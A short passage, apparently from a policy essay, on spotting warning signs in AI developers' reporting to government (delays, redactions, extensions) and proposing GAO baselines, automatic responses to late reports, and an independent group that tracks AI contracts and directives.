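Each of these can have an innocent cause. A new developer may miss a deadline through inexperience, and a court that grants every extension may have received only good requests. Several at once are more worrying, especially if they begin just after a change of officials or a public quarrel with a company. To establish a baseline, the GAO should record delays, redactions and extensions from the first quarter and publish the totals.

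Some responses can be automatic. If a report is ten days late, the recipients should have to announce the delay, and the auditor should visit the company. People outside government should also keep their own records, because the GAO may come under pressure. Forethought suggests an organisation that tracks executive orders, agency directives, AI purchases and reclassification decisions. Such a group could compare agencies' contracts with the access that developers report, and ask about any contract with no matching report.
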